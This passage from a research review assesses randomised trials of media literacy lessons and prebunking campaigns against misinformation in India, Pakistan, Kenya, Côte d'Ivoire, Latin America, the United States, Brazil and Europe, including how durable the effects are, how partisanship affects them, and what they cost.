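- Do people use what they learned when a falsehood flatters their own side?
- Do lessons change what people share, buy and vote for?
- Do the skills still work on convincing AI-generated video and audio? A habit of looking for visual mistakes becomes less useful as models improve, while a habit of checking other sources might last.
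- Which harms require the audience to be deceived?
- How much harm do safeguards prevent once forgers have tried other tools?

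## Trials where literacy is low

Most people who take part in misinformation experiments read well and use the internet every day. *Sustaining Exposure to Fact-Checks* (Bowles, Croke and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which more than 80% of the studies focused on the Global North. A developer who loosens a filter exposes a much wider public to misinformation, including villages where many adults never got past primary school. If media literacy lessons fail there, they could replace safeguards only in countries that already have good schools.

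In this research, "low literacy" can describe people who read with difficulty or people who read well enough but have little practice judging what appears on a phone, which researchers call low digital literacy. Many trials in poorer countries reached only the second group, and some reached neither.

### Tips and games that take minutes

In April 2017 Facebook put tips for spotting false news at the top of users' feeds in 14 countries. WhatsApp, which Facebook owns, later printed a version in Indian and Pakistani newspapers. The advice was simple, such as being sceptical of shocking headlines. During India's 2019 general election, a team of political scientists tested six of the tips on two groups. The first was 3,273 Hindi speakers who took a survey online. Of these, 76% had degrees and 90% used WhatsApp. The second was 3,744 people drawn at random from the voter lists of four constituencies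 in Uttar Pradesh, a state in northern India. Only 6% had degrees and 11% used WhatsApp, so interviewers read the tips and headlines aloud.

Online, the tips cut the share of false headlines that people rated as accurate from 49% to 44%. The share for true headlines also fell, from 63% to 60%, but discernment still improved by about 17%. When the team retested the same people a few weeks later, it could no longer detect any effect. In Uttar Pradesh the tips made no measurable difference, although people there had more to gain because they rated 62% of the false headlines as accurate.

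This comparison doesn't prove that tips fail for people with little schooling, because the two groups also differed in age, WhatsApp use and how they received the tips. The tips reduced belief in false headlines more online than in the villages, but the team could not show that they also improved discernment more online. Among WhatsApp users, the effect looked similar in both groups, though the villages had too few of them for a precise estimate. The difference may have come from experience with online news rather than schooling. Even online, only 28% of participants correctly answered every question about what the tips had said.

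Inoculation games have not done better offline. In *Gamified Inoculation Against Misinformation in India*, Harjani, Basol and colleagues (2023) tested a game built on the same theory as the prebunking guide Harjani had helped write a year earlier. According to Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025), in *Countering Misinformation Early*, the offline version had no effect. An earlier experiment had reported that *Bad News*, a game in which players run a disinformation operation, helped Indian players, but those players were highly educated English speakers. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) have since cast doubt on that result. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, they found no evidence that the game made people better at telling true Indian headlines from false ones.

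### Lessons with feedback or repetition

A tip sheet doesn't show people whether they are applying its advice correctly. *Countering Misinformation on Social Media Through Educational Interventions* (Ali and Qazi, 2021) tested whether personal feedback helps. The researchers visited 750 social media users in low- and middle-income parts of Lahore, Pakistan, drawn from 150 blocks, each 100 metres square. Participants in the same block received the same treatment.

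One group watched a three-minute video in Urdu about untrustworthy sources, poor-quality images and language, and biased or inflammatory content. A second group watched the same video and then reviewed three false stories they had judged at the start of the visit. The interviewer told them whether they had spotted each one and pointed out the features that suggested it was false. A control group received neither.

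The video alone had no significant effect. With feedback, people's ability to identify false stories improved by 0.14 SD. The gain was 0.12 SD about a week later and 0.15 SD after four to six weeks. However, the Democratic Erosion review, which uses the version of the study published in 2023, classes the improvement as temporary, so it is uncertain whether the gain lasts.

The lesson mostly helped those who needed it least. The effect was almost twice the average among participants with strong digital skills, but among those with weak skills it was 0.07 SD and could have been due to chance. Men improved, but women did not. More women than men could read English, but fewer could connect to wifi or search online without help. After the lesson, women tended to reject true stories along with false ones. Across true and false stories together, the average gain was just 0.076 SD and was statistically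 significant only by a lenient test.

Participants who received feedback also said they were less likely to discuss the stories with friends and family, but they were no more likely to check them online and no less likely to share them. Fifteen months later, Ali and Qazi phoned the participants to ask about Covid-19 rumours. They found no overall difference in beliefs, which they attributed to high general awareness of the rumours by then. Among people who hadn't heard a particular rumour, those who had taken the lessons did slightly better, by 0.09 SD.

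Repetition may work better than a single visit. Athey (2022), in *Inoculation against misinformation*, registered a trial in Kenya of a text-message course that her team developed with the non-profit First Draft News. About 9,000 people took part, and those in the treatment groups received one message a day for five days. One version of the course taught them to recognise misleading reasoning, another taught them how false posts play on emotions, and a third taught both.

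On average, the courses cut people's intention to share false posts by 28% compared with no course. The emotions version did best, and it did no worse than the others even on posts that relied on bad reasoning. Seven to eleven weeks later, 88% of the effect remained. This is a good result for five text messages, and the course would be cheap to repeat before an election. But the participants were English-speaking adults who had answered Facebook adverts and received a small payment, so the trial cannot show whether the course would work for someone who struggles to read a text message.

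The Kenyan team also relied on what people said they would share. Bandiera and Rojas (2025), in *Misinformation Among Migrants*, found that such answers can depend heavily on survey design. They used Facebook adverts to find migrants passing through Mexico and Colombia, most of whom had no steady income. Smugglers use social media to spread false claims about the journey, and migrants who believe them may end up in danger.

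In Mexico, 716 migrants read environmental advice, three tips for identifying false posts, or the tips plus an example of a false post and an explanation of what was wrong with it. Neither version of the tips had a significant effect on what people believed or wanted to share. For the second trial, with 688 migrants in Colombia, Bandiera and Rojas chose tips that had worked better in earlier research, improved the flyer's design, and told participants they would be asked a question about it. They also stopped asking whether each post was accurate. The tips reduced the share of false posts that people wanted to pass on by 21 percentage points, from 63%, and the share of true posts by 11 points, from 75%.

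Bandiera and Rojas suspect that their accuracy questions hid the effect in Mexico, because being asked whether a post is true already makes people more careful. Migrants in the Mexican control group wanted to share only 19% of the false posts, compared with 63% in Colombia. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers changed several things at once, and the Colombian sample was almost entirely Venezuelan. If they are right, asking users "is this accurate?" before they share something on a platform might achieve much of what the lesson does without teaching anyone. The researchers did not test whether the effect lasted beyond the survey.

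### Four successes in nine, or none at all

In January 2024 Democratic Erosion published a review of every randomised trial of media literacy its researchers could find in the Global South. They counted nine interventions and judged that four had positive effects, three had mixed effects and two had no effect. The table gives the number of people who started each trial, even where fewer took part in the follow-up.

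| Place | Participants | Lesson | Verdict of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 470 undergraduates at one university | Eight weeks of training | Positive, but no later test |
| Kenya | English-speaking Facebook users | Five daily text messages | Positive, and still present after 7 to 11 weeks |
| Kenya and Nigeria | 10,531 adults who answered Facebook adverts | Ten tips | Positive for sharing intentions, but no later test |
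| India, online | 3,273 Hindi speakers, mostly graduates | Six tips | Positive at first, then gone |
| Pakistan | 750 people in Lahore | Video, with or without feedback | Mixed |
| 16 countries, rich and poor | 34,286 people online | Four tips | Mixed: no effect in the Global South |
| India, city of Gaya | 1,224 people | One hour of training at home | Mixed: no effect on average |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 1,891 people aged 18 to 30 | Four-minute video | No effect |
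| India, Uttar Pradesh | 3,744 voters | Six tips, read aloud | No effect |

Amar and colleagues write that every media literacy intervention in the Global South before their own had produced null results. That is wrong as stated, and they mention the gain among online Indians elsewhere in the same article. Part of the disagreement probably comes from timing, because they cite an earlier survey by the same group of reviewers, who repeated their search for the January 2024 review. They also give little weight to the Nigerian course because of concerns about its sample size, attendance, and students passing on what they learned.

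Reviewers' judgement also affects how a study is classified. Democratic Erosion recorded no effect of the Côte d'Ivoire video on either discernment or sharing, yet Amar and colleagues report effects of 0.12 to 0.15 SD for the same study. A single label such as "positive" or "null" does not show which outcome the reviewer had in mind.

A narrower version of the claim holds up, which is that before the Bihar trial, developers had no good evidence that lessons would protect the people least able to check a forged video for themselves. All four positive results came from university students or from people whom researchers reached online. None of the nine trials showed a clear gain among people with little schooling or little experience of the internet. The four tips in the 16-country trial did not help participants in poorer countries, even though they were online.

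### A four-month course in Bihar

Bihar is India's poorest state and has about 127 million people. When Amar and colleagues began work there, only 11.5% of the teenagers in their sample owned a phone and 19% used the internet. Rumours reached them mostly through family and neighbours. Among those who did not take the course, 55% believed that exorcism can cure a snake bite.

The researchers wrote a course for these conditions with DataLEADS, a media literacy organisation in Delhi, and offered it with Jeevika, an agency of the Bihar government, as an official programme with a certificate. Jeevika's staff visited homes in 583 villages and asked families with a child in grades 8 to 12 whether the child would like to join a free government course. The researchers interviewed 13,592 interested students, aged 13 to 18. After the interviews, they chose by lot which villages would receive the media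 literacy course, so the two groups of students were equally keen.

The other villages received lessons in conversational English as a placebo. These lessons had the same number of sessions, brought students together in the same way and had the same official approval, but taught nothing about misinformation. Without them, a difference between the groups might have come from spending time in a classroom with an enthusiastic teacher.

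Between November 2023 and March 2024, the students met in community libraries for four 90-minute sessions over 14 weeks. The first session explained what misinformation is and what harm it does. The second covered biases, including people's tendency to accept whatever confirms their existing opinion. In the third, students learned to check a claim and its source, and to decide whether it was worth passing on.

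The last session dealt with rumours spread by a parent, a problem that tip sheets ignore. Students acted out a family dinner at which a parent repeated something false and the child had to respond without being rude. They also had homework between sessions and took summary sheets home.

All the examples concerned health. Teachers taught students to ask who knows about a subject, for instance a community health worker for a question about vaccines, and to be careful with emotional messages and with claims that seem trustworthy only because they come from someone of the same ethnic group. The teachers did not recommend particular newspapers or channels, partly because well-known Indian outlets also spread false stories.

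The students attended three of the four sessions on average, and 53% attended all four. The researchers report intent-to-treat effects, which understate the course's effect on students who attended regularly.

### What the students learned

In the weeks after the last class, interviewers found 12,008 of the students and asked them to judge eight health claims, four true and four false. Teachers had discussed only two of the eight. Students from the course villages were 0.32 SD better at telling true claims from false ones, and the result held when the researchers left out the two claims discussed in class. The effect on sharing was 0.21 SD. Students also became better at judging sources and less inclined to rely on traditional healers or home remedies for serious illness, by 0.21 SD in each case.

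These effects are large for this field. Belief in the four false claims fell by amounts ranging from 0.18 SD for the idea that mobile phone towers cause cancer to 0.44 SD for the idea that cow urine cures Covid-19. For a claim that 55% of people believe, such as the one about exorcism and snake bites, that is a drop of roughly 9 to 22 percentage points. Even the largest drop would leave a third of the students believing the claim after the course.

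About four months later the researchers phoned a random sample and reached 2,059 students. Those who had taken the course were still 0.26 SD better than the English students at telling true health claims from false ones. The interviewers also asked about political stories that had gone viral during India's general election, which was held after the first survey. The course had avoided politics because the government was a partner, but its students were 0.31 SD better at judging these stories too. On both subjects, they were better at rejecting false stories, and the course no longer had a detectable effect on how they rated true ones.

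The political result matters most for anyone who wants lessons to protect people against content that doesn't exist yet. The students did better on election stories, which they could not have done just by memorising which health rumours were false. They seem to have learned a way of judging claims that they could use on a new subject. However, interviewers read claims to the students and asked them to judge them, and people rarely get such a prompt to be careful in real life.

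For each student in the phone survey, the researchers also questioned a parent or guardian, who had not attended the classes. Parents in the media literacy villages were 0.27 SD better at judging health claims than parents in the English villages. The typical mother had left school between grades 1 and 5, and the typical father between grades 6 and 9. This suggests that a course can indirectly help adults with little schooling, but the evidence is limited because the researchers could not reliably detect an effect on parents' other answers. Parents may have learned particular facts from the summary sheets or their children without becoming better at judging new claims.

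The course did less to change what students were prepared to do. The researchers offered students a lottery for a subscription to either a respected Hindi newspaper or a popular entertainment magazine, and invited them to become "truth ambassadors" who would help local government dispel rumours in a crisis. Overall, the course had no effect on these choices. Most students in both groups chose the more public-spirited options, which left little room for improvement.

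Boys became more willing to act, but girls did not, although both improved equally at telling true from false. Amar and colleagues attribute this to social rules that penalize girls for contradicting people in public. Across the course villages, students were less likely to say that they would pass on a false story from a friend, but no more likely to say that they would correct the friend. If a forged bulletin spreads through a village by word of mouth, a trained listener may therefore stop repeating it but not tell the neighbours that it is false.

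### What could explain the result

The Bihar course succeeded where earlier lessons for similar people had failed, but it differed from them in so many ways that the researchers cannot say which difference mattered. They evaluated the course as a whole and list this as the main limitation.

The researchers favour the amount of teaching as the explanation for the new trial's effects. Students received six hours over 14 weeks, far more than a short video provides. A one-hour training session that Badrinathan ran in the homes of adults in the same state in 2019 had no average effect. In the new trial, students who attended only one session gained nothing measurable, and gains on most outcomes required three sessions. But the students who kept coming may have differed from those who dropped out, so the researchers warn against relying on this comparison.

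Results from other countries cast doubt on whether more hours are enough. The five text messages in Kenya had a lasting effect. Democratic Erosion found no sign that intensive programmes worked better than light ones, though it noted that none of its nine was as intensive as some existing courses. The longest comparable trial outside a classroom took place in South Africa, where Bowles and colleagues worked with the fact-checking organisation Africa Check. Every two weeks for six months, Africa Check sent social media users three fact-checks on WhatsApp, as a short text or as a podcast.

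After six months, people who received the fact-checks were 0.06 SD better at judging stories the fact-checks had not covered. This small gain appeared only among participants who also took monthly quizzes that paid more for correct answers about the fact-checks. Participants quizzed about pop culture improved little because, without the incentive, they paid less attention. A one-sentence text worked better than the ordinary podcasts and as well as a podcast with sympathetic hosts. Nearly half of the participants had dropped out by the end. Those who remained did not change where they got their news or how often they checked it.

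Amar and colleagues cite the South African trial in support of long programmes, saying that its effects were closer to theirs. But its effect on judging new stories was about a fifth the size of theirs, and its participants were quite different, with an average age of 28 and 89% having secondary education. The trial does show that adults who can do something else with their phones need a strong reason to keep paying attention, which the classroom gave participants in Bihar.

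Government backing may also have helped. Badrinathan told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that this was the most important lesson of the study, since it persuaded parents to send their children and encouraged students to take the classes seriously. The placebo group had the same backing, so backing alone cannot explain the difference between the two groups. But the course might not have worked without it, either because fewer students would have attended or because they would have found the teachers' claims harder to believe. Only a trial that offered the same course with and without government backing could settle this.

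Official backing also has drawbacks. Because of the government partnership, the lessons left out politics and the researchers could not ask families which party they supported. They instead estimated it by asking local leaders how each caste tended to vote. By that rough measure, the course worked equally well for households of different parties. John Marshall, a Columbia University political scientist who co-wrote the South African study, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that some politicians benefit from misinformation and may not want schools to teach children how to spot it.

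Age is a third possibility. Teenagers are used to being taught, and school gives them a reason to remember what they hear. The only other successful long course among these trials, in Nigeria, also taught students. But the parents in Bihar gained almost as much as their children, so young people are not the only ones who can learn these skills. Adults may lack someone who comes back every three weeks and expects them to have done their homework.

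The setting probably made the result larger, because a good course can make more difference in a place with few books, few phones and many false beliefs about medicine. The course was also a rare opportunity, and more than 95% of parents in both groups said they would enrol their child again. Although the trial took place in a state with low literacy, it did not teach the state's least literate teenagers. The students had volunteered, and they were still in school at an age when many in Bihar have left, as 42% of pupils there drop out before grade 10.

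The teachers were also unusual. DataLEADS chose 50 people from 400 applicants, including journalists, professors and fact-checkers, and trained them for two days. A different organisation recruited the English teachers. Amar and colleagues therefore cannot separate the effect of the material from that of its teachers, and they caution against assuming that the course would work in ordinary public schools elsewhere in India.

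### What it costs to teach a pupil

The course cost about $4.84 per student in full. At that price, UNESCO's worldwide media literacy budget for 2022 and 2023 would pay for about a million students, and the state has 127 million people. Amar and colleagues estimate that the course would cost less than $1 per student if existing public school teachers taught it and one-off expenses such as writing the curriculum were left out.

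Nobody in the trial received this cheaper version. The researchers avoided public school teachers because many are overworked and often absent. Pupils are often absent too. When surveyors visited Bihar's public schools in 2022, only half of the enrolled children were there, whereas students in the trial attended about three quarters of their sessions. If the effect shrank in proportion to attendance, a fall in attendance to one half would reduce the gain in discernment from 0.32 to about 0.22 SD. The cheaper version would still return much more per dollar, provided that ordinary teachers taught the material as well as the journalists and fact-checkers did.

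By comparison, participants who completed the South African trial received an average of $9.74 for surveys and quizzes alone, about twice the full cost of teaching a student in Bihar. Tips and text messages can be far cheaper than either, and a government could send them again before each election. Democratic Erosion recommends this for most countries because effects usually fade. The plan is reasonable for people who can read the messages, but villagers in Uttar Pradesh heard the tips read aloud and showed no improvement, so repeating them there could bring no benefit, even at a low cost.

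Besides money, the course in Bihar took at least six hours of students' time after school, in families where that time competes with paid work and caring for relatives. It is unclear how often students would need to repeat it. The researchers measured the effect for four months on average, and most of the students were still too young to vote. A 15-year-old would have to remember the course for three years before it could protect their vote, and no trial discussed here followed a successful course for nearly that long.

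Two newer projects should help show which parts of a course are worth funding. Badrinathan told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the team's next study, in Brazilian public schools, would compare two ways of teaching media literacy to find out why such courses work when they do. Loyalka (2023) registered a trial in India, *Testing Digital Literacy Interventions for Improving the Ability to Spot Misinformation Online*, with about 5,000 young people from low- and middle-income families in 400 classrooms. Some classes would learn skills for checking information, some would discuss values, some would do both and the rest would do neither.

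Loyalka's design can show whether students need better skills or a stronger reason to use them, which the Bihar trial could not. But it tests students about ten days after the lessons, too soon to tell whether any gains in skill or motivation last. Both projects also teach people who are still at school. Marshall told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that how to reach adults who have left school remains an open problem. Those adults are the great majority of voters in most elections.

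## Trials where politics is polarised

Adults bring party loyalties to a lesson as well as gaps in their schooling. A voter who knows how to check a photograph may not bother when it embarrasses a politician they dislike. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means judging a claim partly by whether it suits one's own side. A forger can exploit this by targeting people who would like the content to be true.

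### An hour's lesson before an Indian election

*Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* (Badrinathan, 2020) tested an hour of teaching at home on 1,224 adults in Gaya, a city in Bihar, during India's general election in May 2019. Participants needed their own phone with WhatsApp and at least six months of internet access, which ruled out about four in five households.

Interviewers showed people how to run a reverse image search, which finds earlier copies of a picture online, and how to use Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site. They then went through a flyer that corrected four false political stories and gave six tips. Some people got four stories that favoured the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), and others got four that went against it. A control group heard about plastic pollution instead. People took the lesson in, as fewer than 5% were wrong straight afterwards about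 either of two stories the interviewers had just corrected.

Interviewers came back about two weeks later, after people had voted but before the results. They showed everyone 14 stories, 12 of them false, and asked whether each one was false. On average, the lesson made no significant difference.

The average combined different results for BJP supporters and non-supporters. Six of the false stories favoured the BJP. Among non-supporters, people who had taken the lesson spotted 0.277 more of these stories than people who had not, or roughly one extra story for every four people taught. Among BJP supporters, people who had taken the lesson spotted 0.135 fewer, or about one fewer for every seven. On stories that went against the BJP, the lesson had no significant effect on either group.

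Badrinathan asks for more work to establish whether the loss among BJP supporters is robust, noting that American researchers have found little evidence of such backfiring. The gain among other voters is ambiguous too. Opponents of the BJP would want to call a pro-BJP story false anyway, so their better scores could come from learning, partisanship or both. The test also had so few true stories that someone who had become suspicious of everything would have scored well.

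The lesson also had little room to help, because people already classified 9.91 of the 12 false stories correctly, and fewer than 10% believed each of the six least popular ones. Party workers and election officials were knocking on the same doors several times a day, so one more visitor may have made little impression. The lesson was openly about party politics, which may have made people defensive. Democratic Erosion found no other case among its nine trials in which a lesson made any group worse at spotting falsehoods.

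### Changing motives in Côte d'Ivoire

*Reducing Misinformation in a Polarized Context* (Gottlieb, Adida and Moussa, 2022) reports a trial in Côte d'Ivoire that taught skills and also tried to weaken people's reasons for believing falsehoods. The country has had two civil wars between north and south, and region still correlates with religion, ethnicity and party. In 2021, a video falsely said to show Ivorian migrants under attack in Niger set off clashes in Abidjan, the largest city, that killed one person. The video showed the Nigerian army arresting members of Boko Haram.

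The researchers recruited 2,919 people aged 18 to 30 in Abidjan. Half watched a four-minute digital literacy video from the National Democratic Institute (NDI), an organisation that promotes democracy abroad, and the other half watched one about saving money. Some people in each half also heard one of three messages that taught no skills. In the "empathy" message, an actor with a name and home village from the other side of the country's divide described a personal hardship. In the "norms" message, members of the listener's own group described good everyday experiences with the other group. In the "popularity" message, a famous comedian said that kindness had made him successful.

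Two to six weeks later, 1,891 of the participants judged 12 news items, eight of which were false. Overall, they did about as well as guessing. The literacy video changed neither what people believed nor what they would share. The empathy message made people better at judging the items, and the improvement came from items that their loyalties would have pushed them to get wrong. The comedian's message made people less willing to share false items but not true ones. Amar and colleagues report effects of 0.12 to 0.15 SD for this study, which match the effects of the norms and popularity messages on sharing, not the video's.

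The norms message made people worse at judging the news by making them more likely to believe false stories that favoured the opposition. None of the three messages reduced hostility between the groups, though the researchers had expected them to work that way. NDI later said the messages had effects "in unexpected directions".

Gottlieb and colleagues overstate their evidence when they write that their study "conclusively shows" motivated reasoning. They had not planned in advance to separate the items people wanted to get right from those they wanted to get wrong. A third of the participants dropped out, another 336 changed their answer about which side they belonged to, and some results lost statistical significance when the researchers handled those people differently. The test may also have been too hard for a four-minute video to help. There was a hint of improvement on the easier items,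 though it could well have been chance.

Their figures on sharing are more informative. On average, people said they would share 40% of the false items. They recognised 18% of the false items as false but would share them anyway. Nearly half of the intended sharing therefore came from people who had already judged the item correctly and did not need a lesson in spotting it.

People may share political news to show which side they are on. *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth* reports a randomised experiment on Twitter during the 2022 American midterm elections. It models sharing as a mixture of persuasion, partisan signalling and concern for one's reputation. Making users aware of misinformation before they shared worked better than fact-checks or an extra confirmation click. It reduced the sharing of false news and increased the sharing of true news. The researchers think such measures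 work partly by reminding people of their reputation, which does not require them to learn a new skill.

### Election rumours in the United States and Brazil

*Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) reports three survey experiments on claims of election fraud in the United States and Brazil, where Donald Trump and Jair Bolsonaro had each refused to accept defeat. Corrections often worked better on people whose side gained from the false claims than on others, which suggests that political loyalty did not stop people from learning.

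Before the 2022 midterms, some Americans read about Republican judges and officials who had rejected Trump's claims about the 2020 election. Others read a prebunk, which warned them that they might meet false claims and explained how officials keep elections secure. A control group read about something unrelated. Among Republicans, 32.5% of the control group accepted that Joe Biden had rightfully won, compared with 43.8% of those who read about the judges and officials and 38.5% of those who read the prebunk.

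The researchers ran a similar experiment in Brazil in February 2023, seven weeks after Bolsonaro's supporters had stormed Congress. Among the third of respondents who felt warmest towards Bolsonaro, 20.0% of the control group had confidence in the 2022 election, compared with 28.2% of those given a prebunk based on material from the election authority.

This pattern arose partly because 61% of participants in the first experiment were already as sure as the scale allowed that Biden had won, so only the others could become more certain. Most Republicans and most Bolsonaro supporters also remained unconvinced. The effects of the Republican sources had mostly faded a month or two later, but the prebunk still reduced some beliefs about fraud in December.

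The third experiment tested the forewarning, which inoculation theory treats as important. Some Americans read facts about election security with a warning that others might try to mislead them, and some read the facts alone. Among Republicans, 41.3% of the control group believed the false claims, compared with 24.4% of those who read the warning and the facts and 19.7% of those who read only the facts. The facts alone also improved five of six measures of trust in elections, while the version with the warning improved none. When the researchers compared the two versions directly, they could show a difference on only one of the six measures. They suspect that the warning made Republicans sceptical, since most Republicans regard fact-checkers as unfair.

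Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, tested whether a language model could write prebunks. They recruited 5,432 registered voters in the last days of the 2024 American presidential campaign. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the material, which most participants received through a chatbot and the rest as an article. A placebo group received AI-written material on voting plans or on the voting rights of people with criminal convictions. Everyone then read two published articles that spread rumours about either non-citizens voting or dead and impossibly old people on the electoral rolls, and rated their agreement from 0 to 10.

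After reading the rumours, the placebo group's belief in them rose by 0.19 points, while the prebunked group's fell by 0.13. This effect of 0.32 points was in the same direction for Democrats, independents and Republicans. About a week later, after the election, 0.20 points of it remained. People also became less inclined to believe rumours on the topic that their prebunk had not covered. But Republicans had started at around 7.0 and Democrats at around 2.5, so the effect was only about a fourteenth of the gap between the parties.

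The prebunks also raised confidence in the national count slightly, by 0.16 points. After the election, which Trump won, the researchers could no longer detect this gain. Republicans' confidence in the election rose by several times the prebunks' effect.

Participants in these experiments had an easier task than those in the Gaya trial. The researchers gave them the facts, so they did not have to decide to check anything, and in most cases asked for their views straight afterwards. In Gaya, people had to remember a method for two weeks and choose to apply it to new stories, which gave loyalty more chance to interfere. Specific facts also have narrower effects. Democratic Erosion's *Correcting U.S. Election Misinformation* (2024) concludes that corrections work best on the particular claim they address and less well on broad beliefs about fraud.

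The fraud claims had also circulated for years, so there was plenty of time to prepare the facts. GPT-4o could speed up that preparation for a new rumour, but only once someone has identified the rumour.

### Why Sudanese commenters rejected a fake

Political loyalty can also keep people from believing a fake. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter posted a recording on X in which the head of Sudan's army, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, appeared to discuss attacking civilians. The Sudanese fact-checkers Beam Reports found that it was AI-generated. Mohamed studied 106 of the most-liked comments under the post and found that about 82% expressed distrust and 9% expressed trust.

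Few of the distrustful comments mentioned AI. Mohamed assigned each comment one to three themes, and AI accounted for only 10.3% of the themes. Distrust of the presenter made up 37%. Another 19.2% were objections to the facts, for example to the presenter's claim that al-Burhan is the head of the Muslim Brotherhood.

A further 16.4% came from comments that disputed the presenter's account but not the recording. One argued that it was reasonable for the army to use buildings near its bases. The percentages fit a total of 146 themes, which would mean that about 24 of the 87 distrustful comments did not question the recording. The 82% figure therefore overstates how many people recognised the fake.

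Mohamed concludes that political views protected people more than any ability to recognise AI, and that a better-targeted fake could do more damage. This is plausible, but some of the comments could also reflect media literacy. Media literacy courses teach people to doubt a source that gets a basic fact wrong, and a commenter can do so sensibly while also disliking the presenter.

The study also covers an attempt to claim the liar's dividend. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol said that a leaked recording of him was AI-generated, although it was authentic. Of 105 comments, 91.4% rejected his excuse. Many commenters pointed to the overlapping voices and inside jokes, which they thought AI could not imitate. They were right that the recording was authentic, but this way of judging becomes less reliable as voice models improve.

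People were less sure about videos of Hemedti, the leader of the paramilitary force fighting the army. Army supporters had spread a rumour that he was dead and that new footage of him was fake. Beam Reports questioned 378 people who had seen a video of him after the rumour began, and 47.4% thought it was fake or were unsure.

None of this comes from an experiment. The comment analysis covers two posts on one platform, and the most-liked comments show what active users approved of, not what most viewers thought. Mohamed left out comments that contained profanity and had to infer beliefs from comments that weren't answers to a question about authenticity. Commenters who recognised the fake may have seen no need to say so.

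### Lack of skill or lack of will

Supporters of different parties often disagree about which stories are true, but this alone does not prove motivated reasoning. Someone who trusts a party may honestly find good news about it more likely. Gottlieb and colleagues acknowledge the problem and cite the political scientist Andrew Little, who argues that many results credited to motivated reasoning also fit ordinary belief updating. In Gaya, the largest gap between BJP supporters and others on any story was only about 9 percentage points. Badrinathan contrasts this with gaps of up to 80 points between Democrats and Republicans over the false claim that Barack Obama was not American by birth.

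Experiments can separate the explanations better by changing one thing at a time. If people mainly lack information or skill, teaching should help them even on stories that flatter their side. The fraud experiments support this, since Republicans and Bolsonaro supporters often gained the most from plain facts. If people mainly lack the will, changing their motives should help even when they learn no skills, and the empathy message in Côte d'Ivoire is some evidence for this. Both explanations can be true, and they may apply to different behaviour. Facts can change what partisans believe, but many people still share stories they know are false.

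The Bihar school trial is the strongest evidence that a general course can work where politics is divided, as its students also became better at judging election stories. The Gaya trial took place in the same state, so Bihar's voters can be taught. Leaving party politics out of the lessons may have helped, if the political content in Gaya made BJP supporters defensive.

However, an average gain on political stories does not show that students got better at judging the ones that favoured their own party. In Gaya, the problem appeared only when Badrinathan separated people by party and stories by the party each story favoured. The school trial found no difference between parties, but it measured party support only roughly. The students also answered the political questions after the election, when party feelings may have cooled. Nobody has yet given a course as long as the school one to adult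 partisans and tested them, during a campaign, on falsehoods that favour their own party.

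## Prebunking campaigns on social media

Adults who left school long ago are unlikely to sit through a four-month course, but they do see adverts. For a few cents a person, a campaign can show a short prebunking video before a YouTube clip or between two Instagram stories. Google and its partners have run such campaigns in several countries and have mostly tested whether viewers can name a manipulation technique when asked. The harm from a forged news bulletin, however, comes from what people do unprompted, such as forwarding the clip or staying at home on polling day.

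### Naming the technique in a headline

Later campaigns borrow heavily from a trial on YouTube. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) tested five animated videos they made with Google's Jigsaw unit. Each video lasted about a minute and a half and warned viewers about one manipulation technique, such as emotional language or a false choice between two options, using a harmless example, in one case a scene from the cartoon series *Family Guy*. In six online experiments with 6,464 paid participants, the videos improved the ability to recognise the technique by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations.

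The researchers then ran two of the videos as adverts for American adults who had recently watched political or news videos. The adverts reached about 5.4 million people, of whom 967,347 watched for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, YouTube showed a random 30% of these viewers one headline and asked which technique, if any, it used. One headline presented better schools and less crime as the only two options. The 22,632 people who answered included a control group that had not seen a video, and viewers did about 5% better than this group. This gain fell just short of the smallest effect that the team had decided beforehand to treat as meaningful.

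Even that figure may overstate the benefit. Viewers could skip the adverts, so the trained group consisted of people who had chosen to keep watching, while nobody in the comparison group had faced that choice. Every test headline contained a manipulation technique, so people who had only become more suspicious would also have scored better. At five cents a view and about five more correct answers per hundred viewers, each extra correct answer cost about a dollar. Half of those answers were given within about 18 hours of the video.

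*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain from a trial on Instagram in February 2025. The researchers showed 375,597 people aged 18 to 34 in the United Kingdom a 19-second video that used a fake headline linking yoga to cancer to warn about emotional manipulation. An Instagram poll later asked which technique another invented headline used. Among people who had watched the video, 60% answered correctly, compared with 38% of a comparison group, a gain of 21 percentage points. When the researchers repeated the poll five months later, the gap was 22 points.

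The first poll collected 806 answers to a single question with two options, "fearmongering" and "false dilemma". Most users in the untrained comparison group gave a frightening headline the wrong label, a worse result than the 50% expected from guessing. Part of the gain may therefore come from viewers learning the researchers' term for something they might have distrusted anyway.

The groups also differed in ways unrelated to the video. Instagram does not let advertisers assign users at random, so the researchers drew the comparison group from people born in April, July and October, a sensible substitute. But they polled only viewers who had watched at least half of the video, about 12% of the people it reached, and fewer than 1% of those polled answered. People who watch at least half of an advert about manipulation probably care more about the subject than the average user.

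If the 21-point gain is real and people who scrolled past learned nothing, the average gain across everyone reached would be about 2.6 points. This is the figure to compare with the intent-to-treat effects of the classroom trials.

The five-month result is weaker still. Both groups scored about six points higher than in the first poll, even though the comparison group had still not seen the video, so the mix of people answering had probably changed. Van der Linden and colleagues could not tell whether anyone had answered both polls, and they acknowledge that the second poll may have drawn the more motivated viewers.

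### Reaching 120 million Europeans

The largest prebunking campaign so far ran around the European Parliament elections of June 2024. Google, Jigsaw and Moonshot, a company that works against online harms, made three videos about the techniques of scapegoating, taking information out of context, and discrediting people. They aimed the videos at people aged 45 and over on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. According to Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Misinformation in Europe*, the videos reached over 120 million people, and at least 1.5 million viewers, or about one in 80, became better at recognising the techniques.

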